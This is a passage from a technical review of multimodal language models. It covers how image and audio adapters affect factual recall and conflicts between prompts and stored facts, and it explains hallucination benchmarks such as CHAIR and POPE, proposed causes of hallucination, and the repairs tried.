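| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP | Late | 33.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |

The drop was slightly larger in points for subjects identified early, but slightly smaller as a share of the score from names, at 41 versus 45 percent with CLIP and 44 versus 50 percent with SigLIP. Early identification made little difference by either measure. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the information was present but didn't reach the question in time.

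The form of the visual tokens may also matter. Krojer and colleagues found that these tokens resemble middle-layer text when they enter the language model. The perceptrons that fetch facts learned to do so from early-layer representations of names, so they may not respond to visual tokens for a tower that arrive in a middle-layer form. The layers suited to that form come after the fetching step. The model could therefore fail to retrieve facts about a tower even if the tower is recognisable from the first layer. This explanation is an inference from separate findings, and none of these studies tests it.

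Some indirect evidence fits the inference. Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 did no worse on general benchmarks when visual tokens skipped the first few layers, so those layers seem to add little to the visual tokens. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports that image vectors in PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model with 18 layers, changed little between layers until about layer 11. Replacing the image vectors in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4 hardly changed the model's predictions. The same replacement at the text positions changed them drastically, but this is less surprising because it also overwrites the position that produces the next word.

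Layers that barely change a vector are unlikely to add many facts to it. But Shanbhag and colleagues used only 100 to 200 pictures for most of their tests and didn't test factual recall. A better test would be to train an adapter to make its output for known subjects resemble early-layer text vectors, then check whether recall improves while recognition stays the same. Ashok and colleagues propose a simpler change, adding factual questions about the pictured things to the captions usually used to train adapters. They didn't try it, but it could show whether an adapter can learn to supply this kind of access.

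### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Even when a model can recall a fact from a picture, it may treat the fact differently than when the subject is named. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the same subject using either its name or its picture. They tested each model only on subjects it recognised and facts it could recall from both the name and the picture. The table shows how often the models gave the stored fact instead of the answer in the prompt.

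| Model | Building's country, name → picture (%) | Artwork's artist, name → picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 → 83.0 | 5.6 → 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 → 2.9 | 13.1 → 6.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 → 98.9 | 25.9 → 74.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91.1 → 98.3 | 37.4 → 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 → 34.8 | 4.0 → 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.9 → 83.4 | 24.2 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 → 55.5 | 14.5 → 24.5 |

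All the models except Gemma-3-27B ignored the prompt more often when the question contained a picture. Ignoring the prompt gives the true answer here, but it would be a problem if the prompt contained a correction or more recent information. The effect also depends on the kind of fact. For celebrities' birth years, the difference was at most about 3 points.

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to when attention at the subject's position connects the subject to the contradicting statement. With a typed name, this happens early enough to keep the perceptrons from adding the stored fact. With a picture, it happens too late, so the perceptrons add the fact as usual. Consistent with this, switching off a run of early or middle perceptrons at the image positions made the models follow the prompt more. Blocking attention from the subject to the statement had a large effect for names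 but little for pictures.

Copying image vectors from late layers into the first layer made the models follow the prompt about as often as they did with names, though the effect was weaker in Ministral. The same kind of intervention had done little to improve factual recall in LLaVA.

Other results suggest that the form of the vectors matters as much as timing. When Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false statement with the picture used in the question, the models followed the prompt more often. The picture in the question took just as long to process as before, but it now matched something in the statement. A different picture of the same subject had a weaker effect. Step-by-step reasoning, which should turn the picture into a name, mostly failed to close the gap between pictures and names. In Gemma-3-12B it narrowed the gap, but mainly by making the model ignore the prompt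 more often when the subject was named.

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are also among the models in which Venhoff and colleagues found early recognition and almost no loss of recall. So a model can recall facts nearly as well from pictures as from names and still weigh those facts differently against the prompt.

### Cultural knowledge in newer models

Models released since GPT-4o still score lower when a less familiar subject is pictured rather than named. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,090 concepts, such as regional dishes and traditional instruments. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 67.7 on factual questions that named the concept and 40.2 when a picture replaced the name. Among the open models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters fell from 52.2 to 33.7, and Qwen3-VL with 32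 billion fell from 47.1 to 28.1.

Nikandrou and colleagues kept the pictures that the models couldn't identify, so this gap isn't the same as the one Venhoff and colleagues measured. GPT-5.2 scored only 44.6 on naming the concepts. If it had answered correctly about 67.7 percent of the concepts it recognised and none of the others, it would have scored about 30 on the picture questions, but it scored 40.2. The estimate is rough, because the scores allow partial credit and a model can sometimes answer without knowing the exact name. Still, failed recognition could account for the whole gap in GPT-5.2.

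De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) found a similar pattern for heritage sites in the Philippines. In *Tanawpamana*, they asked seven models which of four areas each of 499 sites was in, giving either the site's name or a picture of it. All seven did worse with the picture. Gemini-3.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 91.2 to 83.6 percent, while GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 each lost 24.0 percentage points. De Leon and colleagues read a sample of Gemini's errors and found that it had mostly mistaken one site for another and given the other site's location.

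Teaching a model to name a concept in a picture isn't enough for it to recall facts about that concept. Nikandrou and colleagues took three open models and trained only the adapter, one concept at a time, on a picture the model had failed to recognise. The models then named the concept in that picture at least 98 percent of the time, but in a different picture of the same concept at most about a quarter of the time. On factual questions about the concept in the training picture, they scored between 16 and 21. Training the language model's last layer instead gave scores of 14 to 17.

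An adapter comes before all the layers that fetch facts, so changing it should avoid the problem of late recognition. But the advantage was only 2 to 5 points, which suggests that the training mostly taught the adapter to trigger the right name when asked for it. Huang and colleagues' edits to LLaVA-1.5's adapter did more for connected facts, perhaps because they redirected pictures to people and places that the old adapter could already signal to the language model.

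## Hallucinated objects and details, and which part causes them

A system can recall every fact it needs and still describe things that the picture doesn't show, a problem that appeared in the first adapter-based models. Shown a photograph of a refrigerator containing yogurt and strawberries, LLaVA wrongly said that there was strawberry yogurt. "Visual Instruction Tuning", the paper that introduced LLaVA, interprets this mistake as a sign that the model sometimes treats a picture as a "bag of patches", registering the yogurt and the strawberries without working out how they relate. The same photograph also showed a weakness with small print. To name the brand of the blueberry yogurt, a model has to read a label that covers few pixels, which the paper suggests would take higher resolution and broader knowledge.

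Zhu and colleagues saw MiniGPT-4 produce irrelevant text after its first training stage. In their captioning test, they had ChatGPT check whether each caption included everything in the human-written captions. MiniGPT-4's captions did 66.2 percent of the time and BLIP-2's 27.5 percent. The test favors long captions and doesn't penalize a caption for mentioning things that aren't in the picture.

*Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (Agrawal, KV and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the model gets wrong. The model may mention an absent object, such as a bowl of fruit on an empty kitchen counter. It may give a real object the wrong attribute, such as calling a blue car red, or the wrong relation, such as saying someone is jumping over a fence when they are standing beside it. Models also misread or invent text, as LLaVA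 did when it read an 8 as 18. Most research covers only absent objects, because they are the easiest to count.

### CHAIR and POPE

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects in a model's caption with the objects that people have recorded for the picture. It gives two scores:

C_I = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

C_S = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

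If a caption of a kitchen mentions eight objects and two of them are not in the image, its C_I is 2/8, or 0.25. For C_S, the whole caption counts as hallucinated, as it would with only one absent object.

C_S therefore rises with the length of the caption, so a model can improve its C_S just by writing less. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 15 percent chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others. A caption with four objects then has a 48 percent chance of containing an error (1 − 0.85⁴), and a caption with eight has a 73 percent chance.

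POPE asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a fork in the image?", instead of using captions. *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each set has 500 images with six questions each, for a total of 3,000 questions. For each image, three questions are about objects in the image and three are about absent ones. The absent objects may be random, popular (common across the whole collection) or adversarial (often found with the objects that are present).

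A model that always answers yes gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, an accuracy of 50 percent. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are right, is also 50 percent. Its recall, the share of present objects it confirms, is 100 percent. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667

An F1 of 66.7 percent can therefore come from a model that never looks at the image.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, tested three systems on POPE. Their precision and recall figures imply the error rates in the last four columns:

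| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Present objects denied (%) | Random absent objects accepted (%) | Popular (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 74.1 | 21 | 21 | 32 | 39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 84.2 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.4 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last two models make very different errors, which the accuracy column doesn't show. LLaVA-1.5 answers yes too often, while Qwen2.5-VL rarely accepts an absent object but misses more than a fifth of the objects that are present. A hallucination test that counted only false yes answers would give Qwen2.5-VL a nearly perfect score.

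Scores also vary between research groups. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 77.9 percent in Xu and colleagues' tests and 80.9 percent in Qian and colleagues'. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.1 percent for what appears to be the same model. Many proposed repairs gain less than this seven-point spread, so a repair's score is only comparable with a baseline from the same group. CHAIR scores vary less. Three groups put LLaVA-1.5's C_S between 50.8 and 52.8 percent, so about half of its detailed captions mention something that isn't in the image.

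Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, notes that neither POPE nor CHAIR covers every attribute or relation. Huang recommends reporting the share of yes answers with POPE, and caption length and correct content with CHAIR. Attributes and relations appear to be much harder for models than the presence of objects. Jing and colleagues tested these with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog is red or is standing on a table. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 56.0 percent on attributes (F1 68.9) and 56.4 percent on relations (F1 69.4), compared with 84 to 91 percent on POPE. If the set has equal numbers of yes and no answers, as POPE does, the attribute and relation scores are barely better than always answering yes.

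### What usually goes together

The most common explanation for hallucination is the language prior. A language model learns from text that forks go with plates, so "fork" is a likely word in a description of a table whether or not the picture shows a fork. Results on POPE support this explanation, since LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reports 35 percent of the adversarial objects as present but only 14 percent of the random ones.

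The encoder might be making the same mistake, if it represents a table with plates much like a table with forks. To test this, Jing and colleagues gave CLIP pairs of sentences of the form "There is a fork in the image", one naming an object in the picture and one naming an absent object. CLIP was right 83.3 percent of the time with random objects, 87.3 percent with popular ones and 86.0 percent with adversarial ones. Since its accuracy was no lower with adversarial objects than with random ones, LLaVA's extra errors on adversarial objects probably arise after the encoder. They don't necessarily come from the language model's original training on text, because LLaVA's language model was also trained on captions and conversations in which plates and forks appear together.

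Contrastive decoding tries to cancel the prior. The system predicts the next word twice, once from the real picture and once from a version distorted with noise, and it favours words that the real picture makes more likely. With a common setting, the score of a word w is

s(w) = 2 log p(w | picture) − log p(w | noisy picture)

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a fork on a table that has none. With the real picture, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45. With the noisy picture, it relies more on what tables usually hold and gives "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25. Each answer's score is its probability with the real picture, squared, divided by its probability with the noisy one. "Yes" scores 0.55²/0.75 = 0.40 and "no" scores 0.45²/0.25 = 0.81, so the answer changes to "no".

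In Xu and colleagues' tests, contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 77.9 to 80.8 percent, but it mostly made the model answer "no" more often. The share of absent objects the model accepted fell from 35 to 14 percent, while the share of present objects it denied rose from 9 to 25 percent. The noisy picture still produces visual tokens, so the subtraction also removes anything the model does regardless of the picture, including a habit of answering "yes" learned in multimodal training.

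### Looking in the right place

Better evidence for the language prior is that a model's internal vectors can contain the right answer when its text is wrong. *Encoded but Unused* found this in at least 77.5 percent of LLaVA-1.6's errors about colour, material and shape.

Attention patterns fit this result. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, averaged LLaVA-1.5's attention over 100 photographs. Each layer of the model has 32 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention step. In the middle layers, the heads that draw most on the image focused on the region that mattered for the question. In the last layers, attention moved away from that region and returned to places that some first-layer heads focus on whatever the picture shows. This is weaker evidence than a probe that finds the right word, because a model that attends to the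 right patch may still misidentify what is there.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, measured influence on the answer instead of attention. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so it splits exactly into a part from the image positions and a part from the text positions:

O = O_image + O_text

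For each head, they estimated how much the current word's score would change if they removed either the image part or the text part and kept the other. They used a gradient, which takes one extra calculation per word instead of one for every head. In some heads, the image part lowered the score of a word such as "fork" while the text part raised it. They then weakened the text part in a few of the heads where the two parts conflicted and text had the most influence.

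LLaVA-1.5's C_S fell from 52.8 to 34.2 percent. Leaving objects out doesn't explain the drop, because the captions became slightly longer and the share of real objects they mentioned hardly changed (77.3 to 77.8 percent). Mean POPE accuracy rose from 81.4 to 87.7 percent.

This is good evidence that the text positions contribute to hallucination, but they carry more than a language prior. By the middle layers, the question's text positions already contain information from the image. Qian and colleagues showed this by blocking attention from the answer to the image while still letting the question attend to it. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE fell by less than 2 points. Most of the visual information needed to answer POPE questions therefore reaches the answer through text positions, so Cheng and colleagues' text part must include some of it.

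Their ablation also complicates the explanation. They adjusted two kinds of heads. In the first, text supported the current word and the image opposed it, as the language-prior account predicts for a hallucinated word. In the second, the image supported the word and text opposed it. Adjusting only the first kind lowered C_S to 34.7 percent, and adjusting only the second lowered it to 35.2 percent. If text overriding the image were the whole problem, the second adjustment should have had a much smaller effect. Weakening text in either set of heads may help mainly because it makes the model rely more on the image overall.

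### Changing what the encoder sees

Xu and colleagues argue that research has neglected errors that begin on the visual side. They changed only that side of LLaVA-1.5 and measured mean accuracy on POPE:

| Change | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Noise added to the image | 0.739 |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 0.751 |
| Smaller CLIP encoder | 0.822 |
| SigLIP encoder | 0.864 |

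Worse visual input causes more errors. But noise and shrinking remove detail before the encoder receives the image, and a person would also make more mistakes with such pictures. These two tests therefore don't measure how many errors on clear photographs come from the encoder.

Replacing the encoder with SigLIP, the more relevant test, raised accuracy by 2.2 points and removed about one error in seven. The two replacement encoders produce vectors of different widths from the original, so LLaVA's adapter couldn't have accepted them unchanged. Xu and colleagues don't report how they refitted it, and part of the difference may come from the new adapter. An even better encoder might prevent some of the remaining errors.

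They also compared 500 images on which LLaVA-1.5 answered ten questions correctly with 500 on which it made at least one mistake. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and its caption's vector averaged 0.158 in the first group and −0.122 in the second. Crowded scenes could explain the gap without any fault in the encoder, since they are harder to answer questions about and to summarize in a caption.

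Xu and colleagues also searched for tiny changes to an image that would reverse the model's answer. Changing each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255 was usually enough. They conclude that the visual vectors lie close to the boundary between a right answer and a hallucination. But neural networks of all kinds, including image classifiers with no language model, are vulnerable to changes chosen this way, and such changes almost never occur by chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the model handles ordinary photographs.

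The encoder may be more responsible for errors in attributes and relations. In Jing and colleagues' sentence test, CLIP scored only 61.6 percent on attributes and 60.2 percent on relations, where guessing would give about 50. But the test uses only CLIP's vector for the whole image. The smaller LLaVA scored higher on both, at 64.7 and 67.6 percent, so CLIP's scores aren't an upper limit on the information in its patch vectors.

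### Testing the parts separately

Jing and colleagues tested the language model from a trained LLaVA on its own by replacing each picture with a typed list of the objects in it. The language model answered between 99.3 and 100 percent of the POPE questions correctly, compared with 84 to 91 percent when the full system had the picture. They conclude that the main cause of hallucination must be the encoder or the adapter.

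That conclusion doesn't follow, because the model only had to check whether "fork" was on the list. The language prior matters most when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, so a complete typed list is a poor test of it. The same experiment gave a different result for attributes and relations, which the typed text also described. The smaller language model scored 68.3 percent on attributes and 63.2 percent on relations, and its relations score was 4 points lower than with the picture. The larger model scored 75.4 and 84.3 percent. A large share of the attribute and relation errors therefore remains even when the encoder and adapter aren't used.

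Jing and colleagues tested the adapter by training linear probes on its input and output. Image classification accuracy fell from 96.3 percent at the input to 96.2 percent at the output on the easiest dataset, and from 72.0 to 70.8 percent on ImageNet. The adapter keeps nearly all the information about the main subject of a picture, as Chandhok and colleagues also found. But probes for the main subject can fail to detect the loss of smaller details, such as a fork at the edge of a table.

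In Jing and colleagues' last test, the adapter's output for a picture had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the embeddings of the words in the caption. They suggest that this lack of alignment could be one cause of hallucination.

But a working adapter doesn't need high similarity, since GLM-5.2's visual tokens are no closer to word embeddings than random vectors are. The low similarity is also an average over all pictures, so it can't explain why a model hallucinates on only some of them.

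Shen and colleagues' comparison of adapter designs provides stronger evidence that the adapter causes hallucinations. POPE scores ranged from 57.2 to 82.9 percent, so a poor or undertrained adapter can cause many hallucinations by itself, though scores probably vary less among well-trained adapters.

Agrawal and colleagues changed how visual information enters Video-LLaVA, a model for video and images with a frozen encoder and a projection layer. They averaged the visual tokens, attached the average to the embedding of every word in the prompt, and trained a second projection to bring the result back to the usual width. The score rose by 9.33 percent on the pairs of confusable pictures that Tong and colleagues chose to expose failures of the encoder, and by 2.99 percent on one version of POPE. The encoder hadn't changed, so some of the missing details must already have been in its output,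 in a form or a place that the language model didn't use.

### Captions that teach a model to guess

The training data could produce hallucinations even if every caption were accurate. Suppose forks are too small for the encoder to detect, so it gives nearly the same vectors for tables with and without them. If captions mention a fork for 60 percent of these tables, the training loss is lowest when the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.6. A system that always writes the most probable word will then mention a fork every time and be wrong for the other 40 percent.

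HallE-Control (Zhai et al., 2023), which presents a captioning system, argues that hallucination arises when captions contain finer details than the encoder can confirm. The LLaVA-1.5 paper reports that raising the image resolution reduced hallucination, even though some of the training descriptions contained errors. It similarly suggests that a model learns to hallucinate when many captions describe details too fine for it to make out.

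The way developers collected long descriptions probably made this worse. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's descriptions without seeing the pictures. Zhu and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 to give as many details as possible and to "say everything you see", and told it to continue if the description had 80 tokens or fewer. Even after they cleaned up the results, this procedure favoured a model that keeps going after it has described the obvious things.

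Later results are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. Xu and colleagues found that 87.0 percent of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned absent objects on CCEval, a test of detailed captions developed by Zhai and colleagues, compared with 50.8 percent under CHAIR. The share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 14.2 to 34.8 percent, so caption length alone can't explain the difference. But the two tests use different pictures and scoring methods.

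A direct way to test whether captions contribute to hallucination would be to train the same adapter twice on the same pictures, once with full captions and once with captions that leave out details a probe can't find in the encoder's output. If the second system made fewer errors while mentioning as many visible objects, the full captions would be a cause. None of the 2025 and 2026 hallucination studies discussed here makes this comparison.

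### Long answers

Hallucinations become more common towards the end of a long answer. *ADAPT* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that average attention to visual tokens drops by more than 40 percent as the answer grows. In the paper's example, the model first attends to the aeroplane in the question, then to one side of it, and finally to the whole scene, at which point the hallucinated words appear. The paper concludes that the model relies on the image at first and on its language prior by the end.

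Some of this drop occurs because attention weights add up to 1, so every new token takes a share. If a model gave equal weight to all positions, going from 50 text tokens to 250 would reduce the weight on each of 576 visual tokens by about a quarter, with no change in how the model processes the image. Cheng and colleagues make the general point that the image's share of attention can rise or fall simply because the competing text has changed, and that a head can attend strongly to the image without affecting the next word.

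A model usually describes the largest and clearest objects first and the smaller, harder-to-see ones last. Errors would therefore cluster late in the description even if attention stayed constant.

Experiments that change attention are more informative. When Qian and colleagues blocked attention from the answer to the image, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 14.6 to 32.4 percent. The same change made little difference on POPE, where the answer is a single word. Long captions need continued access to the image, probably because the model can't store every detail in advance in the words of a general request such as "describe this image". However, the experiment removed all of this attention, and the natural decline in attention is much smaller.

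### What repairs achieve

Qian and colleagues tested several repairs on LLaVA-1.5 under the same conditions. None requires retraining the model. The POPE column averages results across the three kinds of absent object.

| Repair | POPE accuracy (%) | C_S (%) | C_I (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 |
| Contrast with a noisy picture | 84.1 | 58.2 | 16.1 |
| More attention to the image | 84.6 | 28.8 | 7.9 |
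| Weaken heads that favour text | 83.2 | 33.2 | 7.5 |
| AllPath, Qian and colleagues' method | 85.3 | 26.6 | 7.2 |

The same method can affect the two tests differently. Weakening the heads that favour text removed more than a third of the hallucinated captions but did not improve answers to the yes-or-no questions. Contrastive decoding with a noisy picture helped slightly on POPE but made captions worse. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, however, contrastive decoding lowered C_S slightly, from 52.8 to 51.6 percent, so its effect on captions may depend on the settings.

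AllPath strengthens some heads and switches off others, choosing them separately for each type of question. The choice depended heavily on the answer format. When Qian and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on right and wrong answers, the rankings from two sets of yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.82. When they turned the same material into multiple-choice questions, the correlation with the yes-or-no ranking fell to 0.12. Heads that seem to control hallucination may partly control how the model answers a certain kind of question, so a repair that works on POPE could be correcting a bias toward answering yes.

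Xu and colleagues took pictures that LLaVA-1.5 handled correctly, made altered copies that triggered a hallucination, and retrained the model to bring the text's vector closer to the original picture's vector than to the altered copy's. Mean POPE accuracy rose from 84.2 to 88.1 percent. When they used false captions written by GPT-5.5 instead of altered pictures, accuracy reached only 84.9 percent. They take this as confirmation that the errors have a visual origin.

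Cheng and colleagues had blamed the text side, and their repair brought the same model to 87.7 percent. The two repairs were based on opposite diagnoses, but their results were within half a point of each other. A repair in one place can prevent an error that began somewhere else. Strengthening the visual signal and weakening the text signal both shift the balance towards the image. Xu and colleagues also trained the encoder, adapter and language model together, so their gain can't be credited to the visual side alone.

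The two methods differ more on captions. Xu and colleagues' training lowered C_S only from 50.8 to 49.4 percent, while Cheng and colleagues' method of weakening the text part lowered it from 52.8 to 34.2 percent. In long descriptions, the balance between image and text seems to matter more than the quality of the visual vectors. However, Cheng and colleagues' method takes more than twice as long to produce each word.

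A further approach trains the model to depend on the picture. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, compare the probability of a good answer y under normal conditions with its probability when the text can't attend to the image:

gain = log [p(y | picture, question) / p(y | question, image blocked)]

If a model calls an apple red with a probability of 0.90 with the picture and 0.85 without it, the picture has hardly affected the answer, and the gain, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is only 0.06. If it calls an apple green with a probability of 0.60 with the picture and 0.05 without it, the gain is 2.5. Training rewards a larger gain as well as generally better answers. Xiao and colleagues report fewer hallucinations in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and they match the results of competing methods using a quarter of the preference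 data.

This fits the language-prior account well, because the training directly penalizes confidence without the image. But a model can also raise the gain by getting worse at guessing when the image is blocked, which wouldn't improve its perception. Like the other repairs, this one can't restore a detail that the encoder never captured. Cheng and colleagues likewise don't expect their method to fix errors in perception or in reading text.

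### Whether "poor alignment" explains anything

Researchers often attribute hallucinations to poor alignment between a model's visual and textual vectors. The hallucinations can't be the only evidence of poor alignment, because they are what it is supposed to explain. Supporting this explanation requires a measure of alignment that doesn't depend on the model's answers, and evidence that changing the alignment changes the number of hallucinations while the encoder and language model stay the same.

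The similarity between visual tokens and word embeddings is close to zero even in systems that work well, so it is not a good measure of alignment. A better measure is whether the frozen language model can use a distinction that a probe finds in the encoder's output. By that measure, poor alignment causes some errors. The clearest case is Zhang and colleagues' work on car models, where training only the adapter corrected most of the wrong answers. Those errors were wrong names rather than invented objects, but Shen and colleagues' POPE scores suggest that poor alignment also leads models to report absent objects when the adapter is weak.

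The fork on the empty table usually has a different cause. The model probably fills gaps in weak visual evidence with things that tend to appear together, a habit that its training on text and on over-detailed captions could both have taught it. The term "poor alignment" mostly labels these errors without explaining them. LLaVA-1.5 accepts absent objects far more often when they are typical of the scene, and reducing the influence of the text removes about a third of its hallucinated captions without any change to the adapter.

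## Audio and speech adapters

Audio systems have the same three parts as image systems, but a recording is ordered in time and can last for minutes. A recording of speech also combines the words with the speaker's voice and emotion and any background sounds. A spoken question about the Petřín tower contains the tower's name, so the language model doesn't have to recognise the tower before recalling a fact about it, as it would with a photo. An adapter that turned speech into something like typed text could give access to all the language model's facts, but it would lose the tone of voice.

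### Shortening the sequence

Many audio systems use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which produces 50 vectors per second of audio, or 1,500 for a 30-second recording. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto et al., 2025) estimates that a text token takes about 320 milliseconds to say. At that rate, a transcript of the same recording would have about 94 tokens. Unless the adapter shortens the audio sequence, the language model would get about 16 vectors for each text token.

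The simplest remedy is to join neighbouring vectors end to end, as patch merging does for images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SLAM-ASR, a speech recogniser that joins five vectors at a time. With an encoder of width 1,280, this turns 1,500 vectors into 300 of width 6,400. A two-layer perceptron then reduces each to 2,048 numbers and expands it to the 4,096 that the language model needs. Its two matrices hold 6,400 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 4,096 weights, or about 21.5 million. Joining the vectors loses no information, but reducing them to 2,048 numbers can lose detail.

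A query transformer can shorten the sequence further. BLIP-2's version produces the same number of vectors for every input, so an hour of speech would get no more vectors than a second. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu et al., 2023) therefore applies its query transformer to windows of about a third of a second, each containing 17 encoder vectors. A single query condenses each window into one vector, so the 1,500 encoder vectors for 30 seconds of audio become about 88, still in order.

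*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, describes an encoder that produces 25 vectors per second and an adapter that halves that rate with a convolution.

| Stage | Vectors for 30 seconds | Vectors per text token |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-style encoder output | 1,500 | 16 |
| After Llama 3's speech adapter | 375 | 4 |
| After SLAM-ASR's adapter | 300 | 3.2 |
| After SALMONN's adapter | 88 | 0.9 |

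Even SALMONN's short sequence preserves nearly all the words. On clear audiobook recordings, SALMONN's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and inserted words as a share of the words spoken, was 2.1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for Whisper.

### What each system trains

SLAM-ASR is the audio counterpart of Merullo and colleagues' experiment, with both the encoder and the language model frozen. Ma and colleagues trained the adapter on 960 hours of audiobooks in four hours on four GPUs. Their best version had a word error rate of 1.9 percent on clear recordings and 3.8 percent on harder ones.

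Most of that accuracy depends on the encoder. With Vicuna as the language model, the error rate on clear recordings was 7.07 percent with the smallest Whisper encoder and 2.58 percent with the largest. When the adapter received only the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands, with no encoder, the error rate was 68.95 percent. HuBERT Large, an encoder trained on speech without transcripts, gave 4.53 percent, which fell to 2.30 percent after the encoder was trained further on the audiobook transcripts. The adapter was trained on those transcripts in both cases, so training the adapter alone didn't make up for what the encoder lacked. Similarly, captions produced with the BEIT image encoder improved greatly after the encoder was trained to classify images.

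The frozen language model also contributes a skill learned from text. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) reports that recognition depends on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current word and repeat what came after it. In SLAM-ASR, some pairs of heads attend to the speech vectors for the word the model has just written, presumably to help it find the next word.

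SALMONN has two frozen encoders, Whisper's for speech and BEATs for other sounds. The original weights of its language model, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, are also frozen. Tang and colleagues trained the query transformer and small matrices added to the language model, a method known as LoRA. These two parts have about 33 million weights in total. Because the LoRA matrices were trained too, SALMONN's results don't come from an adapter alone.

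Alibaba's Qwen-Audio keeps the language model frozen and trains the encoder and a linear adapter, according to Ma and colleagues. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) lists three training stages for the successor, Qwen2-Audio: pretraining, instruction training and training on preferences between answers. For Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba trained a new encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni does substantially worse on reasoning tests than the text-only model it builds on. Typed questions bypass the adapter, so the language model's weights must have changed.

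For Llama 3, Meta first trained the encoder on about 15 million hours of untranscribed speech. It then trained the encoder and a 100-million-parameter adapter together while keeping the language model frozen. For part of the training data, the language model generated answers to the transcripts of 60,000 hours of recordings, and the encoder and adapter were trained to produce the same answers from the model when it received the audio instead. *AudioChatLlama* (2023) pursued the same goal with a frozen Llama 2. This method should preserve access to stored facts, but it doesn't train the adapter to pass on tone, because a cheerful and a weary reading of a sentence have the same target answer.

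| System | Encoder | Language model | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAM-ASR | Frozen | Frozen | Two-layer perceptron |
| SALMONN | Both frozen | Original weights frozen, LoRA trained | Query transformer on short windows |
| Qwen-Audio | Trained | Frozen | Linear |
| Llama 3 | Trained | Frozen | Convolution, transformer layer and linear layer |

### The same question typed and spoken

Early results from SALMONN suggest that a model can recognise the words in a spoken question and still fail to recall the answer. SALMONN scored 41 percent on factual questions read by a speech synthesiser, while Vicuna scored 77 percent when given Whisper's transcripts of the questions. SALMONN transcribes about as well as Whisper, and it followed the instruction to answer 98 percent of the time. Vicuna could therefore produce many facts that SALMONN failed to produce, though the LoRA matrices may have disturbed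 SALMONN's recall.

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same questions in typed and spoken form. The questions came from SpeechMMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and four BBH tasks, which test reasoning. The BBH tasks come from a run with slightly different settings.

| Questions | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|
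| SpeechMMLU | 73.5 | 70.2 |
| BBH, overall | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Following directions | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Order of adjectives | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 64.8 | 56.8 |
| Chains of claims about who is lying | 89.6 | 52.0 |

The model lost only 3 points on knowledge and 13 on reasoning, mostly because of the last task, where its spoken score was close to chance for a question with two possible answers. At least in this heavily trained model, recalling a fact from a spoken name seems much easier than keeping track of several spoken statements.

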